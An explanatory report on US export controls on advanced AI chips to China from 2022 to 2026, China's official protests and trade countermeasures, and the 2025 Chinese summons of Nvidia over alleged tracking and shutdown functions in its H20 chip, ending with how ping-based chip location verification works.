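# China's official response to US chip controls and alleged chip backdoors

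## The US chip controls and the Chinese bodies that answer them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before selling the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it has widened that requirement several times. The Chinese government has responded with protests, restrictions of its own, and pressure on Chinese firms to buy chips made at home. It added a security complaint in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates network and data security, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market.

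The chips at issue are accelerators, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of them wired together and need more to run it afterwards. Nvidia designs the ones most in demand, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. US export controls apply to these chips even in Taiwan because the controls also cover certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

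The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and decides on licence applications under a stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" they have a real chance of approval. Some of the most reported changes since 2022 altered only the review policy and did not change whether a licence was required.

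### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted both chips and the means of making them. Exporters now needed a licence to send China processors above a set performance level, computers that contain them, or items for a Chinese supercomputer. The rules also restricted manufacturing equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips past stated limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), published that day, gave China's military modernisation as the main reason and human rights abuses as another.

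The performance threshold in these rules combined computing speed with interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by slowing the interconnect and leaving the rest of the chip largely unchanged, as it did with the A800 and H800.

BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the new rules dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test and added "performance density", which relates a chip's computing power to its size. A density limit stops a designer from splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each pass. The rules also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so that a firm could not buy through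 a foreign subsidiary. The legal texts apply this requirement to Macau and "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

The rules measure a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. The strictest category of controls starts at a TPP of 4,800, and a second test brings in some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2025).

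On 2 December 2024 BIS again targeted chip manufacturing, putting controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American suppliers may not serve without a licence, and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor in an AI accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) states that one aim was to impair China's development of its own chip industry. Chinese officials had been pursuing such an industry for years before the controls, so their later preference for domestic chips is hard to read as a reaction to American pressure alone.

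In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rollback left lawyers unsure which older provisions survived. On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified in guidance that the 2023 licence requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had remained in force throughout (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

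### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia created the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits. It uses the same Hopper architecture as the H100, with much of the computing power removed. Nvidia's specifications give it about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 2,370, about half the 4,800 threshold. This makes it a poor chip for training models. However, it reads data from memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. That makes it rather good for running finished models, because the chip must fetch a model's parameters over and over to answer users.

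Chinese buyers at first rejected Nvidia's export versions. By early 2025, they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that US officials told it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the two areas where the H20 was still strong. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected the change to cost it $5.5 billion.

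Three months later Washington reversed itself. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. The licence requirement stayed, but the government was now willing to grant licences. It emerged in August that officials expected 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had published no regulation to that effect, and Fortune (2025) also quoted a company filing that warned of possible litigation over the payment. Chinese customers had therefore seen Nvidia lose and regain permission to sell the chip within about a hundred days, on terms that were not set out in law.

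The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. Its memory is only slightly faster than the H20's, at about 4.8 terabytes per second against 4. Moving from the H20 to the H200 is therefore a large gain for a company that wants to train large models, but a smaller one for a company that mainly serves existing models.

BIS opened the way for H200 sales on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The ceiling is a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the conditions are strict:

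- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test samples there before the chips leave, to confirm the capabilities that the exporter has described.

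The relaxation applied only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country such as Malaysia. Beijing's own limits on purchases of both models became a separate obstacle to sales.

### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use chips that they could not buy by renting time on them in a data centre in a third country. BIS concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, 2026). The practice was still legal in August 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a review of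 it by BIS enforcement staff that followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems.

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", in line with a presidential order on terminology. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

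It contains two separate licence requirements. One depends on use and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. That is roughly 750 H100s, by TechPowerUp's estimate, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in the clusters that train leading models. The threshold also counts data centres that are networked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. The requirement can also apply after delivery, if a data centre later begins to serve such customers above the threshold. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

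Under the second requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the US or with a US parent and the exporter meets reporting duties. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these five countries, meaning that chips could reach users who could not have bought them lawfully.

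Data centres that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold received 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable, which is fair given the opinions of 2009 and 2014. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and made it harder for chip factories to clear advanced designs from customers in restricted countries.

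### Backdoors, location verification and remote shutdown

All these controls depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them, which is hard to establish from paperwork after the chips are exported. Some American legislators therefore want a technical check, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require one for exported AI chips. Chinese officials and American advocates have since argued about what such a check would amount to, often using three terms that mean different things.

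A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that lets someone other than its owner read data from it or control it. Location verification checks where a chip is. A remote shutdown function, often called a kill switch, lets an outside party disable a chip.

Location verification can work by having a server at a known place send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. If only the genuine chip can produce a valid reply, the owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The procedure does not read the owner's data or stop the chip from working, and a manufacturer can document it openly.

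A shutdown function can likewise be public and written into the buyer's contract, and it need not report the chip's location. A backdoor is hidden by definition. One product can combine location reporting, a shutdown function and a backdoor, and a secret shutdown command would itself be a backdoor. A buyer who distrusts the seller may reasonably ask what else could travel over the connection used for a location check, and an engineer would have to examine the particular chip and its software to answer. Evidence that a chip can report its location does not establish that anyone can shut it down, and evidence of either capability does not establish that the chip has a backdoor.

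### Which Chinese body does what

"Beijing" is shorthand for several organisations with different powers. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the state and is usually the first to respond. Reuters reported that the day after the October 2022 rules appeared, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing trade measures to keep its "technological hegemony". The ministry does not license exports or regulate companies, so its statements have no direct commercial effect.

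The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) issues protests in much the same language, but it can also restrict trade. It administers China's own export controls, under a law in force since December 2020, and can therefore withhold materials that foreign chipmakers need. It also opens trade cases, such as investigations into whether American goods sell in China at unfairly low prices, and keeps a list of "unreliable" foreign entities whose business with China it can restrict. When both ministries responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026, the Commerce Ministry was the one that warned of countermeasures, though it named none, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

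The CAC enforces the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and it houses the office that reviews technology products for risks to national security. It can also call a company in to explain itself at a *yuetan*, usually translated as a summons or an interview. The meeting is not in itself a penalty. The CAC has no part in setting tariffs or licensing exports, which is one reason its involvement in a dispute over chips drew notice.

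The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition law. It can investigate companies for abusing their market position or breaking the conditions of an approved merger, and it can fine them. It opened a case against Nvidia in December 2024, a week after that month's US rules and more than seven months before the CAC first raised questions about the H20.

Three further bodies can affect whether a chip reaches a Chinese data centre. The customs administration inspects goods at the border and can hold shipments. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has a say over large investment projects, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and telecommunications industries. Either of these two agencies can advise companies to buy Chinese products, and a large Chinese technology company has good reasons to treat such advice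 as an instruction. Antitrust cases and export bans leave public documents, but the agencies often give this advice in meetings or by telephone, and outsiders learn of it mostly from press reports that cite unnamed people.

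## The Commerce Ministry's protests and countermeasures since 2022

The Commerce Ministry mostly works in public, unlike officials who advise companies by telephone. When Washington changes its chip rules, a ministry spokesperson answers a question from an unnamed reporter, and the ministry publishes the exchange, usually within a day or two. It publishes its trade restrictions as numbered announcements. Readers can therefore compare its threats with its actions, which match less closely than the tone of the protests suggests.

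### The statement of 17 November 2026

The ministry responded to the remote-access rule one day after BIS issued it. Beijing News' *美国商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施 商务部：坚决反对* (2026) contains the Chinese text of the response, which is two short paragraphs.

The ministry's statement opens by charging that the United States has "generalized the concept of national security" and abused export controls, in the English version printed in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Chinese verb, *fanhua*, means to apply something too broadly, and official translators more often write "overstretch". With this wording, the ministry concedes that a state may restrict trade for security reasons, which China also does, and disputes only how far the United States has taken this. The ministry also objected that, with the new rule on remote access,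 Washington was interfering in trade between Chinese companies and companies in other countries.

The ministry then accused the United States of departing from the "important consensus" between the two heads of state. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes this phrase as code for the trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in South Korea in autumn 2025. Invoking the truce allows Beijing to blame American agencies without blaming Trump. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, made a similar point to the newspaper, saying that different US agencies have "different practices".

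The ministry said the rule damages market rules, the international trade order and the stability of the global semiconductor supply chain. It gave no figures and did not name any company that had been harmed.

In the second paragraph, the ministry says China hopes to settle the dispute through consultation but will take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way". The ministry set no deadline and did not explain what would count as insisting. BIS had already issued the rule, so the United States had arguably met the condition before the ministry stated it.

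On the same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law to govern conduct abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised "necessary measures", a vaguer term than the Commerce Ministry's "countermeasures".

### How the wording changed

The ministry's first protest, on 10 October 2022, contained no threat, unlike the other three compared here. It responded to the new chip rules and to the addition of 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, which requires American exporters to complete extra procedures before dealing with them. According to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022), the ministry welcomed the removal of nine other organisations from the list as proof that the two sides could solve problems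 together. It also told Washington to abandon its practices immediately and called the new measures "scientific and technological hegemony". The Foreign Ministry had used the similar phrase "technological hegemony" in a better-known remark on 8 October.

By 18 October 2023 the Commerce Ministry had added "unilateral bullying" to its charges that the United States was misusing national security and abusing export controls, according to Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023). The ministry predicted heavy losses for American firms, demanded that Washington lift its restrictions and promised "necessary measures". It repeated most of this on 2 December 2024, when it also accused the United States of economic coercion and of saying one thing and doing another, according to iChongqing's *China Firmly Opposes U.S. Semiconductor Export Control Measures*.

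Over four years, the ministry alleged much the same harm to market rules and supply chains, but its demand changed. In November 2026 it asked Washington to return to talks instead of telling it to withdraw its rule, as before. It also dropped the word "bullying" but made its threat more explicit.

In these four protests, the ministry complained that the United States was withholding chips from China. None of them mentioned tracking, shutdown functions or backdoors. The CAC raised a different concern with Nvidia in July 2025, that the chips on sale might be unsafe.

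In 2026 MOFCOM responded more strongly to a pending American bill than to guidance that had already been issued. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act, which aimed to align other countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones but was still far from becoming law. Three days later MOFCOM said it would follow the bill's progress, assess the effect on China and "decisively take necessary measures". On 4 June, days after BIS issued its guidance on overseas subsidiaries, a reporter asked the ministry about American moves to close "loopholes" in the chip rules. The ministry urged Washington to correct its practices but made no threats, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

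### The American reply

US officials answer that the controls are narrow and protect national security. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a small set of technologies. He defended the December 2024 rules as a way to stop adversaries from using American technology against the United States. *Washington abusing restrictive measures*, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, quotes that defence and dismisses it as a pretext for holding back China's economy.

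Some features of the rules support the American position. The performance thresholds exclude most chips, the remote-access rule exempts recommender systems, and BIS opened a route for H200 sales in January 2026. But BIS wrote in 2024 that it wanted to impair China's ability to build its own chip industry, which is close to what Beijing alleges. American officials can reply that Chinese chip factories could also supply the military. Washington's 2025 request for 15 per cent of H20 revenue is harder to justify, because a payment does not make a sensitive export safer. The word "narrow" also fits the first rules better than it fits a requirement that now covers advanced chips sent to five third countries, with an exception mainly for American-owned recipients.

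### What China did

The table lists the main steps that bear on the chip dispute. The Commerce Ministry took all of them except the antitrust finding.

| Date | Step and legal basis | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | Complaint DS615 at the World Trade Organization (WTO) | US chip controls of October 2022 | No known ruling |
| 3 July 2023 | Export licensing, Announcement 23 of 2023 | Gallium and germanium, all destinations | In force |
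| 3 December 2024 | Export ban, Announcement 46 of 2024 | US military users (paragraph 1); gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for any US buyer (paragraph 2) | Paragraph 1 in force; paragraph 2 on hold until 27 January 2027 |
| 21 May 2025 | Warning under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Anyone helping to enforce US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips | No publicly known penalty |
| 13 September 2025 | Anti-discrimination investigation, Foreign Trade Law | US measures against Chinese chips | Outcome unclear after the 2025 truce |
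| 13 September 2025 | Anti-dumping investigation | US analog chips | Outcome unclear after the 2025 truce |
| 15 September 2025 | Preliminary finding, Anti-Monopoly Law | Nvidia | No publicly known penalty |
| 9 October 2025 | Export controls, Announcements 55–58, 61 and 62 of 2025 | Rare earths, battery inputs, superhard materials | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

China put its objection to the US chip controls on record at the WTO by requesting consultations, the compulsory first stage of a dispute. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists chips, supercomputer items and chipmaking equipment among the goods at issue. *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reported that the ministry called the case a necessary way to defend China's interests. A complainant can request a panel ruling if 60 days of talks fail, but the case seems to have gone no further than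 consultations. In February 2023 Washington was still deciding which other members could take part, and it refused Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to Taipei Times (2023). In a letter answering Taiwan's request to join, USTR also reserved its position that national security is not a matter for WTO dispute settlement. Even a Chinese victory might have changed little, because a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing. The WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments.

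**Gallium, germanium and the ban of December 2024.** China has far more leverage in minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips and in military radar, according to The Straits Times. The July 2023 licensing system for gallium and germanium applied to every foreign buyer and let the ministry see who was using the metals. On 20 October 2023, three days after that month's US chip rules, the ministry announced similar licensing for graphite. It cited national security both times and did not present either measure as retaliation.

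In December 2024, the day after the new US rules, Announcement 46 explicitly targeted the United States. It banned exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also provided that China would "in principle" refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, much like the presumption of denial that BIS applies to chips. The announcement imposed stricter checks on graphite as well.

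Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. The ministry replied on 21 May, without naming any offenders, that anyone who carried out or assisted the US measures might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. A multinational company could therefore face legal risk in the United States for using the chips and in China for citing the guidance as its reason to avoid them.

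In September 2025, MOFCOM opened two investigations on the eve of trade talks in Madrid. In the anti-discrimination case, it objected to US export controls and tariff investigations as an attempt to contain China's progress in advanced chips and AI. It relied on Article 7 of the Foreign Trade Law, which permits China to answer discriminatory trade measures with its own, and on Articles 36 and 37, which deal with investigations. The anti-dumping case concerned analog chips, which are simple, cheap components that handle signals such as voltage. Chinese firms also make these chips. Such a case can end in extra duties, which would help those firms regardless of what happened to the controls on AI chips.

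Two days later the State Administration for Market Regulation announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated competition law. In 2020 the regulator had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker, on conditions that included continuing to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. US controls have since prohibited some of those sales, so Nvidia may have had no way to satisfy both governments. The regulator did not say which acts it objected to. China made three announcements within three days of a negotiation, which looks like preparation for bargaining. According to the White House, China later promised as part of a truce to end investigations of American chip companies, which supports that reading.

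China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 went furthest because they applied to goods made outside China, in effect copying the American method of restricting foreign products that contain a controlled input. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign exporters to get Chinese approval to ship certain products containing even traces of listed Chinese rare earths. The notice covered products with magnets or sputtering targets (blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films), so it reached chip and AI equipment. Applications connected with logic chips at 14 nanometres or below would receive case-by-case review.

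MOFCOM presented China's controls as a routine improvement to its export licensing system and promised to approve compliant civilian exports. When Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff in reply, the ministry accused Washington of a double standard, since the US control list has more than 3,000 items and the Chinese list about 900. Yet in the same remarks it complained that the United States had imposed a string of restrictions in the 20 days after the Madrid talks, including the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to subsidiaries and, according to the ministry, affected thousands of Chinese companies. The controls are therefore hard to see as routine, but China was responding to a broader dispute than the one over AI chips.

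### The Busan truce and its renewals

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and both governments then put measures on hold. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, the ministry's Announcement 70 of 7 November suspended the six rare-earth notices of October, and Announcement 72 of 9 November suspended the second paragraph of the 2024 minerals ban. The law firm Pillsbury says the suspensions end on 10 and 27 November 2026 respectively.

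China renewed both suspensions, but for only two months each. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the rare-earth notices to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The notice on the minerals ban, dated 23 November and reproduced in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), suspends the second paragraph from 28 November to 27 January 2027.

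American buyers did not regain free access to these materials. The ban on sales to military users remains, as do the 2023 licensing rules and the narrower rare-earth controls of April 2025. CFi.CN's market report *关键矿产对美出口暂停延长 供应链预期显著改善* (2026) likewise says that the minerals suspension removes the presumption against civilian sales to the United States but does not open trade completely. The ministry can bring back either measure without a new law or announcement by letting the suspension run out.

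### When a protest leads to action

The notice of 23 November is therefore good evidence of how Beijing treated its own threat. Six days earlier, the ministry had promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. It could have retaliated by doing nothing, but it chose to renew. No countermeasure to the remote-access rule had become public by early December. On 1 December the ministry protested again, against a US advisory warning companies about Chinese laws. It listed export controls among its grievances but announced no new step, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

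The rule was significant for China. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. But Xi had reasons to wait. He met Trump in Shenzhen two days after the threat, and both leaders spoke warmly of the relationship, although the chip dispute stayed open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expected to meet again in Miami in December. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that China may have announced the minerals extension early as a signal to Trump, who had just lobbied for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive. The newspaper found no evidence of a connection, and Wilder thought China had probably planned the extension before then. Zhao Minghao of Fudan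 University offered the simpler explanation that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and could still escalate if Washington went further.

On 5 August 2026, despite the truce, China retaliated against restrictions that the US Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, had placed on Chinese drones, routers, testing laboratories and other products and services. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and stopped American certification agencies from carrying out certain factory inspections. It also barred six US entities from business in China over their role in sanctions related to Xinjiang. The ministry called the measures "overall restrained". Several were similar in type to the American restrictions,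 and none covered rare earths or gallium.

The wording of a protest is a poor guide to what China does next, and circumstances explain more. "Necessary measures" preceded a minerals ban by one day in December 2024, while the more explicit "countermeasures" of November 2026 had led to no further action two weeks later. In December 2024 there was no truce to protect and the Biden administration had only weeks left, so Beijing had little to lose by acting. In August 2026 it had a truce to preserve and chose measures small enough not to end it. China also often delays its response. The WTO complaint came two months after the rules it challenged, and the August measures followed repeated American restrictions, so two weeks without further action is weak evidence that China will leave the remote-access rule unanswered.

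Zhou, the ministry researcher, said the response would depend on how much the rule hurts Chinese companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Both Chinese suspensions expire before then, so Beijing will have to decide whether to renew them before it has seen the rule's full effect.

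## The 2025 summons of Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions

The CAC made its security complaint on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again.

### The notice of 31 July

The technology-policy newsletter Geopolitechs translated the notice, a single short paragraph, in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC began by referring to "serious security issues" that had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips, without saying who had found them. The Xinhua news agency was more cautious, describing the risks as alleged in its English report, which appears in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

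The CAC then gave two grounds: that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" functions in exported advanced chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia's chips were "already mature". It did not name the lawmakers or the experts.

Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links the summons to a proposal that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, made in May 2025. Foster told Reuters that month that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology needed to track chips, and independent experts whom Reuters consulted agreed. He also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technically harder. The CAC may have been referring to this report, which supports the claim about tracking better than the claim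 about shutdown.

Two official documents raised the subject in the ten days before the summons. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and devices, and suggested domestic chips for the most sensitive posts. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that agencies explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Because the plan referred to "existing" features, Chinese officials had a reason to ask what Nvidia's chips could already do.

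The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law without naming specific articles. It set no public deadline and did not specify which documents it wanted.

### What a summons can lead to

Each of the three laws allows regulators to summon a company when they find a significant risk. Geopolitechs identifies the relevant provisions as Articles 56, 44 and 64 respectively. The first covers companies that operate networks, the second those whose data processing creates a risk, and the third those that handle personal information. None of them fits a chip supplier very well, because Nvidia sells the H20 but its customers run the networks and process the data.

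Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits the case more closely, because it penalises suppliers that fail to fix or report security flaws in their products. As the law stood in 2025, a company that refused to correct a flaw, or whose flaw caused harm, faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), a negligible amount for Nvidia.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious than the summons. The Cybersecurity Review Office can open one if a ministry in the review system believes a product may affect national security and if the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a senior Communist Party body, approves. The CAC announced such a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that Micron had failed it. Operators of critical information infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had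 to stop buying Micron's products. Many private companies became wary too, and Micron lost a good deal of business in China.

The CAC demanded an explanation from Nvidia but did not announce a review or restrict purchases. Geopolitechs thought a review likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia failed to satisfy the regulator. Other Chinese authorities were already sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A fall in orders after the summons would therefore not show how much the summons itself had reduced demand.

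The articles on summonses do not require a regulator to publish what it learns, so a case can end without a public verdict on the product. Even a formal ruling may reveal little. The CAC announced that it had found serious security problems in Micron's products but gave no technical details, so outside engineers could not check its findings.

### Did the H20 have these functions?

The notice contains no technical evidence about the H20. The CAC did not name a component, a software version or an incident in which someone had tracked or disabled a chip. It said the tracking and shutdown technology was mature, which is a weaker claim than saying Nvidia had put it in the H20.

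The American proposals do not fill this gap. Legislators who want to make tracking compulsory presumably think that chips do not yet report their location in a form that US officials can use. Foster's remark about built-in technology probably refers to components that an engineer could use to build such a system. Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips holds a unique secret key, which it can use to sign a message proving that it is genuine. A location check needs a key of this kind, but it also needs a network connection to a server and software that responds to that server. The H20 shares its architecture with the H100, so it probably had the key. The key would have made the H20 easier to track, but its presence would not mean that anyone was tracking the chip.

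The shutdown claim also has a basis in what Nvidia could do. The company writes and signs the firmware, the low-level software that runs inside its chips, and could in principle issue an update that restricted them. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with software that recognised one kind of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved the card's speed at it. Nvidia announced that limit and built it in before sale, so it is an example of a manufacturer controlling how buyers use a chip, but not of a secret command sent from abroad.

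Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Read strictly, that statement does not rule out tracking. Nvidia went further a few days later in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

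Nvidia wrote the post partly to answer Americans who wanted shutdown functions in exported chips. It argued that hackers would eventually find and exploit any such function. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave the authorities built-in access. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's statement that "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor." Nvidia distinguished hidden controls from optional software that a device's owner can switch off, such as a phone's location finder.

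Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, because the company would also have denied a real backdoor. Its commercial interest is some evidence against one, since customers everywhere would have had reason to leave if any of them had found a hidden shutdown command. But Nvidia is subject to American law, and a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that the US government might one day compel it to add such a function.

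Chinese state media were not satisfied. In a commentary on 1 August, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily asked how it could trust Nvidia and called on the company to produce convincing proof of security. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown of Nvidia's chips, but did not show that anyone had found such a function in a chip. It also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with backdoors.

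Nvidia would find it very hard to supply the kind of proof that People's Daily wanted. The H20 has tens of billions of transistors, and much of its firmware is closed to customers. An inspector monitoring a server's outgoing network traffic would probably notice regular location reports, but a dormant function waiting for a particular signal might produce no traffic until someone used it. Nvidia could reduce the doubt by giving inspectors its source code and design files, but they would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip to that design. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping their servers off the internet, which blocks outside commands but would not stop a function triggered by a timer.

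Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments of servers at high risk of diversion to China. Investigators hid some of the trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers, which came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia or AMD chips. The operation shows that US officials were willing to track hardware covertly, which makes Chinese suspicion easier to understand. But the trackers are separate devices that a buyer can find and remove, and their use is not evidence about how the H20 works.

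### How a location check works

The method that American advocates favour is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip must return it signed with its secret key. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between chip and server obeys

d ≤ v × t / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. In optical fibre *v* is about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies in ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

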